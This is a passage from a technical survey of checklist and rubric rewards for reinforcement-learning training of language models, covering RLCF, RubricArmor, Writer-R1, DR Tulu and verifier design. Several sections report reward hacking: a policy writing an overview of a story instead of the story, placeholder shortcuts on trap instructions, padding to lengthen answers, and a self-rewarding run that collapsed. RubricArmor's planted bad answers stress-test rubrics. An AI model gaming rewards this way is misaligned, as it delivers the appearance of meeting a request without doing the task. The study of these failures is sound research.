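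Zhang and colleagues gave judge models pairs of responses and changed only the checklist. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the human preference 57.8% of the time with its own checklist and 84.9% with the human-written one. Six other models gained between 22 and 28 points from the same change. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written items, compared with 58.0% with its own full list. Generating more checklists didn't help, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. These gaps are probably wider than they would be on ordinary drafts, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident.

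### Using drafts to find the ways a response can fail

Viswanathan and colleagues call the TICK approach direct generation. They worry that the model may simply repeat the instruction as questions. In their alternative, candidate-based generation, models of different strengths first answer the instruction. Another model then reads the answers and writes a checklist of all the ways a response could fail, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. For the street closure, a directly generated checklist would probably include the cost of the scheme. After reading a few drafts that give a total without saying who would pay it, the model might add an item on funding.

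The researchers compared the methods by generating checklists for InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 instructions with detailed requirements. GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500 instructions, and the researchers themselves rated the checklists for 50 of the easier ones.

| | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: from drafts | People: direct | People: from drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
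| Objective | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| Comprehensive | 69.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Atomic | 98.6 | 99.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Preferred overall | 40.6% | 51.2% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

People rated the lists from drafts 8 points higher than direct lists on comprehensiveness, while GPT-4o rated them 4.4 points lower, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as pointing in the same direction. This disagreement matters because comprehensiveness is the main thing that sample drafts ought to improve. The two sets of instructions differ, which may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-4o also seems to be a poor judge of some of these properties, since it gave direct lists almost full marks for being atomic while people gave them 68.

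The people's overall preference was 28 lists to 19, with three ties, a split that could easily arise by chance. GPT-4o's preference is stronger evidence because it is based on ten times as many instructions. Both also rated the lists from drafts slightly less natural, as one would expect if a model sometimes turns an incidental feature of one draft into a requirement for all of them.

### Training on the lists

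Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote candidate-based checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, which ACE-RL also used. The sample drafts came from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, then wrote two responses to each instruction. The 72B model graded both on every checklist item, with small programs helping to check points such as required keywords, and the response with the higher weighted average became the preferred one. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, about 52,000 pairs, and trained the model on them with DPO.

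Training took about three hours on eight GPUs, but grading the responses took roughly four days on the same number. Selecting pairs by the gap in overall score worked about as well as selecting them by the largest gap on one item, but discarding 90% of the pairs made the results much worse.

They tested the policy on five benchmarks. FollowBench adds constraints over five levels of difficulty, and its hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint. InFoBench measures the share of individual requirements met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and measure how often the policy's response beats one from a GPT-4 model. Skywork and ArmoRM are conventional reward models. In the judge-score row, the 72B model graded each response as a whole.

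| Training signal | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists, direct | 72.8 | 84.3 | – | – |
| Checklists, from drafts | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The RLCF model improved on all four of these and on IFEval, which tests formatting rules that programs can check. No other method improved on all five. The gain on IFEval was small, only 0.1 points under the strictest marking. On FollowBench, the gain was smallest at the easiest level (1.2 points) and largest at the hardest (7.4), although it did not rise steadily in between. One would hope for a larger gain on the most demanding instructions, since the reward scores each demand separately.

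The paper's title overstates the results on general requests. Training with Skywork produced a much better model than RLCF on AlpacaEval, and that model still led by 41.5 to 37.1 after correction for response length. It was also slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. RLCF worked less well on a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 51.7 on FollowBench, while imitating WildChat responses reached 55.8. Checklists look most useful for refining a model that already does roughly what users ask. In the published abstract, Viswanathan and colleagues report that the method also improved instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

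### Do the sample drafts help?

Writing the checklist from sample drafts instead of the instruction alone raised the score on FollowBench by 2.5 points and made no difference on InFoBench. On IFEval, the model trained with instruction-only checklists scored lower on all four measures than it had before that training, but Viswanathan and colleagues note that IFEval scores vary from run to run. They attribute the weaker result to the model's earlier instruction training, which left little to gain from a checklist that mostly restates the instruction.

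Later comparisons have tested how well the two kinds of checklist predict preferences between responses, which takes less compute than training. Shen and colleagues' results strongly favour using sample drafts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a checklist, 42.9% with a checklist it had written from the instruction alone, and 66.8% with one written after reading eight sample responses.

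The lists from drafts also did better with a second judge, Llama 3.1 405B, and on a larger set of human preferences called PPE. Their lead over direct lists ranged from 9 to 24 points across the four combinations, but in three of the four the judge did slightly better with no checklist. The large gain on JudgeBench may also be partly due to the kind of task, since eight attempts at a mathematics problem can help a model work out the answer as well as the criteria, while a story or a policy report has no such answer to work out.

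Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, found no advantage in writing checklists from sample drafts. They tested 100 pairs from RewardBench with newer models, using GPT-5 mini to write the lists and GPT-5 to apply them. TICK's lists, written from the instruction alone, scored the preferred response higher in 75 pairs, and RLCF-style lists did so in 70. That difference means little with 100 pairs, but it doesn't reproduce the gap that Shen and colleagues found. Stronger models may need less help foreseeing how a response could fail.

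The human lists in RubricBench further complicate the case for drafts, because the annotators saw no responses and their lists still worked far better than anything the models wrote. Zhang and colleagues chose this procedure so that annotators would not tailor the criteria to the responses being compared. A list based on drafts can also omit a requirement that every draft overlooks. If all four sample models answer the savings question by assuming an interest rate, nothing in their drafts suggests that they should have asked for one. Drafts therefore seem to compensate for a model's limited ability to infer what an instruction implies, but only when at least one draft meets the implied requirement or fails in a way that reveals it.

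None of this evidence comes from long documents. RLCF trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 English words, so an English document of ACE-RL's average target length would not fit. ACE-RL did train on long documents, but it tried only checklists written from the instruction alone. Sample drafts might help more with long reports, which can fail in ways that are hard to foresee from the instruction, for example by giving one figure in the summary and another in the conclusion. But the model writing the checklist would have to read several long drafts to notice such failures, and drafts from weak models might have such crude flaws that they add little to the checklist.

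### Why a worse predictor can be a better teacher

RLCF's checklists were worse than conventional reward models at predicting which response people prefer. On the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, checklist scores matched the preference 88.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for Skywork and 97.3% for ArmoRM. On the safety pairs they matched it 71.4% of the time, while both reward models were above 90%. The harder chat pairs were the only category where the checklists beat one of the reward models, with 80.7% to ArmoRM's 76.8%. Yet training with checklists improved the policy's results on FollowBench, while training with either reward model made them worse.

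Part of the explanation may be that Viswanathan and colleagues wrote the RewardBench checklists without sample drafts, unlike the checklists they used in training. The RewardBench results are therefore weak evidence about the training checklists.

They also point to Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, who show that a reward model needs more than accuracy to train a policy well. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses. Training by methods such as GRPO also depends on reward variance, which is how far apart the model scores the responses that the policy is likely to write. A reward model could rank every pair of responses correctly and still score them all between 0.70 and 0.71. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting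 the variance to a thousandth raises the bound tenfold. In a simplified setting, they also prove that a policy can improve far more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one.

This theory is relevant to ACE-RL, but it fits RLCF poorly. RLCF uses DPO, where the size of the score gap doesn't matter once a pair is labeled. Variance can still affect which pairs are kept, but Viswanathan and colleagues applied the same 40% rule to the reward models' scores. Razin and colleagues make a more relevant point, that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from those the policy writes. RLCF involved choosing between two drafts from the same 7B model, which RewardBench doesn't test.

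The most likely explanation is that each method trained the policy to do what that method measures best, and the final tests measure different things. FollowBench and InFoBench score a response on whether it meets specific demands, as a checklist does. AlpacaEval measures general preference, as RewardBench mostly does. Skywork predicted preferences better on RewardBench and trained the better policy on AlpacaEval.

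### The universal item

In early experiments, training for checklist completion sometimes led the policy to write an overview of the response instead of the response. A user who wanted a story might get a description of a story with all the right elements. Such an overview can satisfy many checklist items because it mentions everything they cover.

Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context. The item breaks their own rule that an item should cover one aspect, and it is less objective than most of the others. They do not report a run without it, so its effect is unknown.

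The universal item always has the maximum weight of 100, but it may affect the score less than that suggests. One of the paper's examples, a question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, has five other items with weights of 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75. A draft that completely fails the universal item and passes the rest would still score 81 out of 100.

In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) use a stricter version of the same idea. A separate, general check decides whether the response fulfils the intent of the instruction, and the response earns nothing unless it passes both this check and all the specific ones. They measured the effect with trap instructions designed to elicit shortcuts, such as returning the placeholder for a blog title instead of writing a title. The share of responses that took the shortcut fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. The general check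 therefore seems to help, but about half of the shortcuts remained even though responses that failed it earned no reward.

### Measuring a checklist before training

Testing checklists by training a policy on them is expensive. If people have already written checklists for the same instructions, a developer can compare the generated ones with those instead. *RubricRAG* (2026) defines three measures for this: the share of human items that the generated list misses, the share of generated items that match no human item, and the amount of repetition. However, this comparison requires human-written lists, which automatic generation is largely meant to avoid.

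Aich and colleagues looked for measures that need only the checklist itself. To test them, they took 60 checklists that experts had written for professional and programming tasks and made 720 copies with known defects. In some copies they deleted items, duplicated them or merged them in pairs. In others, a model rewrote items to make them vague, needlessly strict, irrelevant or easy to satisfy with keywords. The defects affected a quarter, half or three quarters of the items.

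They then calculated 17 measures for each copy. One of the most informative comes from educational testing. A panel of *N* experts decides whether each item is essential, and if *n* of them say yes, the item's content validity ratio is

$$\frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

With five experts, four votes give a ratio of 0.6 and two give −0.2. The average ratio fell most when the rewriting had made items easy to game, and it fell further as the share of damaged items grew. Deleting or duplicating items barely changed it, but other measures detected those defects.

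A simple statistical classifier identified the planted defect from the changes in the 17 measures 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A language model that read the instruction and the checklist got 56.7%. It judged only 18% of the undamaged lists to be sound, and it never identified the defect in lists whose items lacked the information needed to check them. However, the classifier had an advantage because it was given the change in each measure from the undamaged original. A developer with a new checklist has no such original and would need typical values from many good lists instead.

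The experts on the panel were also simulated. GPT-5.5 invented five specialists for each task and cast their votes. In RubricBench, models often overlook what people consider essential, so a panel like this may well approve a list with the same omissions.

Aich and colleagues found that merging items raised a checklist's average relevance even though it made the list worse, since a merged item touches on more of the task. A developer who automatically selected checklists by average relevance would gradually end up with the coarse items that atomic criteria were supposed to replace. The researchers did not train any policies on the damaged lists, so it is unclear which defects do the most harm in training.

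Tkachenko and colleagues judge checklist items by comparing how often responses from a strong model and a weak model pass them. They collect five responses from the strong model and three from the weak one, and have the verifier check each response against each item three times. An item's gap is the strong model's pass rate minus the weak model's, so pass rates of 80% and 30% give a gap of 0.5. If every response passes, the gap is zero, and a negative gap suggests that the item rewards the wrong thing. Their system writes five checklists from the instruction and the strong model's responses, keeps the one with the largest average gap, and later removes any item with a gap below −0.10.

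This method relies on the strong model being better in the respects that matter. If it also happens to use more headings, an item requiring headings will have a large gap. The gap also can't reveal a requirement missing from the list. To find missing requirements, the system has a model write a response that meets every item, then has a reviewer model that hasn't seen the list look for what the response still lacks. This directly tests the "if and only if" in RLCF's definition.

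The resulting lists ranked responses more like expert lists did, with agreement 9% higher than for the best rival method. Tkachenko and colleagues also trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the lists. It scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, than the same model trained on lists from Shen and colleagues' method.

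## Revising the criteria by comparing strong drafts and during training

A checklist can become less useful as the policy learns from it. Suppose a list has five yes/no items, and each draft independently has an 80% chance of passing each one. A group of eight drafts will almost never all get full marks. If training raises the chance to 98% per item, all eight get full marks in about 45% of groups, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. In some of the other groups, the scores will differ only because the verifier made a mistake. If it wrongly fails one draft on one item and gives the other seven full marks, that draft gets an advantage of about −2.65, although it may be the best of the eight.

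Drafts that meet every criterion on the checklist may still differ in ways that matter to a reader. For example, every report on closing a street to cars might state the cost, while only one explains how uncertain the estimate is. A developer can make the checklist more demanding before training or revise it as the model improves.

### Why errors about the best responses cost most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical reason to concentrate on the best responses. They start from a standard objective in which training raises the reward *r* but pays a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. The ideal solution is

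$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A response's probability therefore grows exponentially with its reward, so the trained model writes mostly what the reward ranks near the top.

Let a response's quality be its true rank among the original model's responses, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the reward has the same spread of values but puts some responses in the wrong order, and let *q(u)* be the true quality of a response that receives reward *u*. The average quality of the trained model's responses is then

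$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

With β = 0.1, a perfect reward gives an average of 0.90. Reversing the reward's order for the worst half of responses leaves the average at about 0.90, while reversing it for the best half lowers the average to 0.60. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reward that ranks only the best 10% correctly comes close to the ideal result after moderate training. Errors in ranking the best responses can look harmless early in training and ruin the policy later, as is typical of reward hacking.

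The theorem assumes a reward without ties, whereas checklists produce many. It also assumes that errors depend only on true quality, so it doesn't cover a reward that favours the longer of two equally good responses. It still suggests where a developer should look for errors, and checklists make many errors there. The researchers tested checklists written from the instruction alone on pairs of responses from a weaker model and pairs from a stronger one. The checklists agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 66.2% of the weaker model's pairs and 40.3% of the stronger model's, with ties counted as errors.

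### Finding new items in strong responses

To improve the lists, Zhang and colleagues collect responses from models stronger than the policy, because the policy rarely writes excellent responses itself. GPT-4.1 first writes a weighted list from the instruction. In each round, the verifier scores all the collected responses with the current list. GPT-4.1 then reads the top two and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes items so that the list separates them better. RLCF also used sample responses, but to find every way they could fail rather than what distinguishes the top two.

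In one example, a user describes a girl's symptoms and asks for the likely diagnosis. Two responses correctly name a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised list includes one item on urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and one on other nerves the clot may affect. Only one response meets them, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers used these lists to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The first three columns of results show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's response to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The HealthBench scores use separate criteria written by physicians.

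| Training | General | Health | Finance | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.172 |
| Imitation of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 |
| List from the instruction alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
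| Four pairs from 16 strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

Training on lists written from the instruction alone produced a worse policy than simple imitation in two of the three domains. Revising the lists by comparing strong responses produced a better policy than imitation in those domains. Most of the gain came from using better responses and more rounds of revision, while drawing responses from 16 models instead of one added between 0.7 and 3 points. In longer runs, policies trained on the original lists soon peaked and then got worse. Policies trained on the most refined lists declined much later, so refining the lists delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

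Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the lists and to judge the results, so that disagreements between two models would not obscure the effect of the responses. As a result, the win rates partly measure how well a list captures GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are more independent and show the same pattern. The evidence is weaker for long writing. Training sequences were at most 3,584 tokens, and the hand-picked general instructions excluded creative writing because it often has no objectively better answer.

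### Attacking a list before training

Strong responses show what a good answer might add, but seldom how a bad answer could pass. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write bad answers on purpose. In their simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks from a list that checks only the name of the capital.

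Their system, RubricArmor, repeats an attack and a repair:

1. An attacker reads the instruction and the list, writes an answer that should pass every item but has a serious defect, and describes the defect.
2. The verifier scores the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate judge, which sees neither the list nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
3. If the judge confirms the defect, a repair model makes the smallest change to the list that would catch it.
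4. The verifier scores the bad answer again. The new list replaces the old one only if the answer now fails an item and a reviewer agrees that the other valid items are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change.

On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired lists identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original lists and 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method. The improvement came from better items, since the average number of items grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 in one test. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers, perhaps because some of the repairs addressed problems that no real answer would have.

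Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor's lists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. On AlpacaEval, they raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.7% to 39.6%, slightly below the 40.0% it reached with *Chasing the Tail* lists. After correction for length, the model trained with RubricArmor's lists scored higher, at 33.6% compared with 31.9%, which suggests that it relied less on long answers.

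In these experiments one model played the attacker, the judge and the repairer, so it will neither use in an attack nor confirm any defect it doesn't detect. An attacker working before training also has to predict what the policy will do. RLAC avoids this by training an adversarial critic alongside the policy to find errors in the policy's actual drafts.

### Letting the writer see the list

The methods so far use the list only to score responses. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for open-ended writing, also shows the policy the list before it writes. The paper calls its lists dynamic because each request has its own, but the list for a given request stays the same throughout training.

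Qwen3-32B writes each list in three steps. It first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, at least half of them specific to that request, and explains what in the text would demonstrate each one. It then merges overlapping qualities and keeps five to eight. Finally, it makes each quality a graded scale instead of a yes/no question, with five to eight levels and a description of the performance at each level. For the quality of an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the text explains the connection.

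Each level covers two points, and the reward is the total score divided by the maximum. A quality with eight levels therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as one with five, even if it is no more important.

Zhao and colleagues expanded 6,000 existing writing prompts to 19,000. For 15,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote five responses, and the policy learned to imitate the one that scored highest on its prompt's checklist. They used the remaining 4,000 or so for reinforcement learning with a relative of GRPO. They also trained a small model, RubricGen-4B, on all 19,000 pairs of prompts and checklists. When a user makes a new request, RubricGen-4B writes a checklist, which the policy uses as guidance.

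The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on WritingBench, on the 100-point scale used for ACE-RL.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.1 |
| Imitation, without lists | 72.5 |
| Imitation, with lists written in one step | 71.9 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 76.6 |
| Imitation, with lists written in three steps | 81.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 86.3 |

Lists written in one step did not improve imitation learning, while lists written in three steps added about nine points. Reinforcement learning then added 4.7 points in both cases, so most of the benefit of better lists came before they were used as a reward.

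It is hard to tell how much of this the policy learned. The lists were used to select the samples it imitated, included in its training prompts, and used again to guide it during the test, and no experiment removed only the guidance during the test. A good list seems to be valuable as a plan. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with no further training, scored 79.6 on its own and 86.4 when it revised its responses using feedback based on RubricGen-4B's lists, though part of that gain may come from having a second attempt. With human-curated lists, the same model scored 83.8, which is surprising because human lists far outperformed generated ones in RubricBench. As with ACE-RL, WritingBench may favour lists that resemble its own criteria.

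That similarity may also explain why the 4B and 8B policies gained 18 and 16 points on WritingBench but only 6 and 5 on HelloBench, which tests long answers, stories and summaries with its own criteria. The 8B policy still scored slightly higher on HelloBench than the much larger LongWriter-Zero, 73.3 to 71.3, with responses about a third shorter. Four human experts also preferred the trained models, rating the 8B version 74.1, compared with 59.2 before training. But they used the same criteria and scale as the model judges, so their ratings also wouldn't measure qualities that those criteria omit.

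### Adding items while the policy trains

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for new items at every training step. For each instruction in the batch, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of drafts, each with one draft from the current policy and one from an earlier version of it. Any meaningful difference that the existing list doesn't cover can become a new item with its own weight. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight items to a list that people wrote. In the published algorithm, the additions count only for that step, and the next comparison for the same instruction starts again from the human list.

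Rezaei and colleagues argue theoretically that missing items distort the update to the policy by at most an amount proportional to the items' total weight. Adding a missing item lowers this limit. But the argument assumes that the new item belongs on the list, and one of their examples shows how that assumption can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and according to one draft, the gas turns limewater milky and no other gas does. Rezaei and colleagues present the claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a good quality that the list overlooks, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. An item based on that claim would reward a false statement, and they instruct o3-mini to base every new item on one of the drafts and not on its own knowledge.

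The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on held-out instructions with fixed human lists, as well as on public benchmarks.

| Reward | Held-out lists | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human list | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human list and RLCF's universal item | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human list and items from single drafts | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
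| Human list and items from pairs, against the initial policy | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human list and items from pairs, against the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new items raised the AlpacaEval win rate by about eight points over the human list alone, but by only two to four after correction for length, so much of the apparent improvement came with longer responses. The table also shows the effect of adding the universal item, which the RLCF experiments did not test. It lowered the score on the held-out lists and raised the length-corrected win rate, as one might expect of an item that penalises padding.

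For research reports, a model may also not know enough about the subject to write a good list. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write reports with citations. Before training, their system searches for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes a set of permanent items. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's drafts for a question, along with the search results the policy retrieved, and writes more items. Positive items reward useful knowledge that appears in some drafts but isn't yet on the list. Negative items penalise bad habits, such as copying a source word for word to make the citations look accurate.

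To stop the list growing indefinitely, the system removes any added item on which all drafts score the same. Of the other added items, it keeps a fixed number whose scores vary most. Removing an item that every draft passes has no immediate effect on training, since GRPO uses only the differences between drafts' rewards. But a later draft that fails the removed item won't be penalised unless a permanent item covers the same point or GPT-4.1 writes the item again. Ranking by variation can also favour ambiguous items, because the verifier answers them inconsistently.

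The trained model averaged 65.6 on four tests of long research answers, up from 53.9 after imitation alone and about the same as the version of OpenAI's Deep Research that the researchers tested (64.9). The evolving items account for only a small part of this gain, since the average was up to two points lower without them, though the gap widened as training went on. In a shorter experiment with fixed lists, searching before writing the items raised the average from 55.6 to 56.7.

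Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from. After 1,000 steps this version scored 58.3, against 59.6 for the original setup, so the method doesn't depend on a much stronger model to write and check the items.

### When the policy writes its own list

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, treat writing a checklist as a research task. Their system, DR-Rubric, takes up to ten search steps to find facts that a good answer needs and mistakes that answers commonly make, then turns the findings into yes/no items. In one version, GPT-5 or Gemini writes the lists once. In another, the model being trained does the research and writes the lists itself, and after each round of training on 1,000 instructions it writes new lists for the same instructions. The start of a round triggers these new lists,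 rather than a difference between drafts.

Checklists written by GPT-5 worked best for research writing. Training with them raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 69.9 to 73.7 on ResearchQA, which checks answers for points drawn from survey papers, and from 39.4 to 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, which judges full reports. After three rounds of training with its own checklists, the same model scored 72.4 on ResearchQA but only 39.5 on DeepResearchBench, so its full reports had hardly improved. It gained more on multiple-choice exams.

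In the experiments, the average score on research tasks also varied with the length of the list. It was 48.7 with five to eight items, 45.4 with 15 to 25, and 50.6 with 40 to 50. The drop in the middle range doesn't match Mei and colleagues' description of the score as rising steadily with length.

DR-Rubric was trained on far less data than DR Tulu but scored higher in this study. The comparison probably understates DR Tulu, because every model had to search a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. DR Tulu scored 67.1 on ResearchQA under those conditions and 75.7 in its own tests.

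The share of self-written lists containing a numerical threshold rose from 3.8% to 41.7% in the second round. Mei and colleagues call this an increase in verifiability, but they measured it by searching for signs such as "≥" followed by a number, a method that can't show whether the number is right. For a question about whether artificial turf causes lung damage, one second-round item required the answer to cite particular annual declines in lung function, so an accurate answer based on other studies would fail it.

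The researchers continued the process with a 30-billion-parameter model to see when it would break. Its average on research tasks had fallen from 51.3 to 22.7 by the fourth round, and training failed altogether in the fifth. A warning sign appeared in the third round, when the share of rewards at or near 0 or 1 rose from 5% to almost 20% while the research scores were still good. Mei and colleagues propose stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its value in the previous round. The rule worked for the two model sizes they tried, but they set it after seeing those results.

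### The cost of changing the criteria

In the medical example, the second response scored 18 out of 20 on the old list and 22 out of 27 on the new one, so its reward fell from 0.90 to 0.81 although the response was the same. GRPO can still compare drafts within a group, because the system scores them all with the same list. But the developer can no longer use the average reward to track progress, since it may fall because the policy got worse or because the list got harder. Even Rubric Dropout, which leaves out random items at each step and adds none, makes the rewards harder to compare.

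Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to keep each list fixed, and add that a fixed list has to be written only once. Anyone who changes the list needs a separate test that stays the same, such as the held-out human lists that Rezaei and colleagues used. Such a test is advisable even with a fixed list, because Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward in training did not always mean better results afterwards.

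Changing the list during training also takes more compute than ACE-RL's approach of writing it once. With online elicitation, o3-mini makes eight comparisons every time an instruction comes up. RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls per list, but makes them all before training.

A list can also drift from what the user wanted. The user in the medical example asked only for the likely diagnosis. Urgent imaging is sensible advice, but it is on the list because one of two good responses mentioned it. The same process could add criteria for the council's report that call for a history of the town's traffic and a comparison with cities abroad, and the policy could learn to write a report twice as long as the council can use. The gap between the raw and length-corrected win rates for online elicitation suggests that something like this happens.

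Most of the systems constrain how the criteria can change. Online elicitation always starts from the human list, DR Tulu never removes its permanent items, and RubricArmor's reviewer checks each change before accepting it. DR-Rubric's self-written version has no such constraint, because the policy replaces the whole list in every round. That may be part of why it collapsed, though no other team ran a comparable stress test.

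## Deciding whether a document meets each item

A checklist influences the policy only through the verdicts on its items, and each training step needs thousands of verdicts. Developers must choose what the verifier reads, what kind of answer it gives and how many items it judges at once. These choices affect how often the verdicts are wrong and determine much of the cost of training.

### From an item to a verdict

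Suppose one question on the council's checklist is whether the report states the cost of closing the street. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest arrangement, in which the verifier reads the user's instruction, the whole draft and this one question, then answers only "yes" or "no". A program converts the answer to 1 or 0.

A bare "yes" doesn't show the developer where the verifier found the cost. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework in which the verifier adds one or two sentences citing evidence. RULERS, one of the systems in the survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, requires auditable evidence for every scoring decision. If the verifier has to quote a sentence, a program can confirm that the sentence is in the draft. Quoting helps less when the verdict is "no", because if the cost is missing there is no sentence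 to quote. Rao and Callison-Burch also caution that a model may write its explanation to justify a verdict it has already reached, so the explanation may not be the reason for the verdict.

Autorubric's verifier can also answer "cannot assess", for example when an item requires the cost to fit the council's budget and the verifier hasn't been given the budget. The developer decides in advance whether to leave such items out of the average or give them partial or no credit. Leaving them out could reward vagueness if vague drafts are the hardest to assess. Models also don't abstain reliably. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the model answered "not applicable" 16 times on a criterion that allowed it, and 10 of those answers were wrong.

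Some items describe faults, such as padding. A padded report should score high on that item because it matches the description, but a verifier might score it low because padding is bad. To prevent this, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) prompts the verifier to score only how closely the report matches the description, with 10 for a full match, and to ignore whether the feature is desirable.

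### Yes or no, three levels, or a score out of 100

A checklist of five equally weighted items can produce six different rewards if each item is marked yes or no, 11 if each is scored on three levels, and 501 if each gets a whole-number score from 0 to 100. More possible rewards mean fewer ties between drafts, but the finer scores help only if the verifier assigns them consistently.

Yes/no answers are the easiest for people to check. But a rough total and a careful breakdown both pass an item such as "states the cost", and a borderline draft gets either full credit for an item or none. A middle level like ACE-RL's halves the credit that depends on a borderline decision, but it also adds a second boundary. The verifier then has to apply both boundaries consistently to every draft.

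Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with short responses. It gave the reference answer 87% of the time on a yes/no question about factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four questions with four levels, where it was usually within one level of the reference. These percentages overstate the advantage of yes/no answers, because always choosing the most common label would score 72% on the factual question and about a third on the others. The model beat that baseline by 15 points on the factual question and by 4 to 22 points on the graded ones. The questions also asked about different things, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

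The pattern of the errors matters more for training. The model rated all 21 "moderately specific" responses as "very specific", which erases a distinction that the policy could have learned from. A uniform bias would do less damage, since GRPO uses only the differences between drafts' scores. Models can also score too low. A later study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), compared model verdicts with human labels on seven sets of short texts with mostly graded criteria. On six of them, all three language models in the main comparison scored the texts lower on average than people did.

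Scores from 0 to 100 can differ even when the responses are equally good. In one of RLCF's examples, the user asks for a sentence with the word "dense", and two good sentences receive 97.3 and 96.6. RLCF discards most pairs with scores this close, but GRPO can magnify such gaps.

Repeating a yes/no question also produces a finer score. If the verifier returns "yes" in 15 of 25 attempts, the draft could earn 0.6. But this score reflects the verifier's uncertainty rather than how much of the item the draft satisfies, so a draft that clearly gives half of the required costs might still get "no" all 25 times.

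### RLCF's scores and programs

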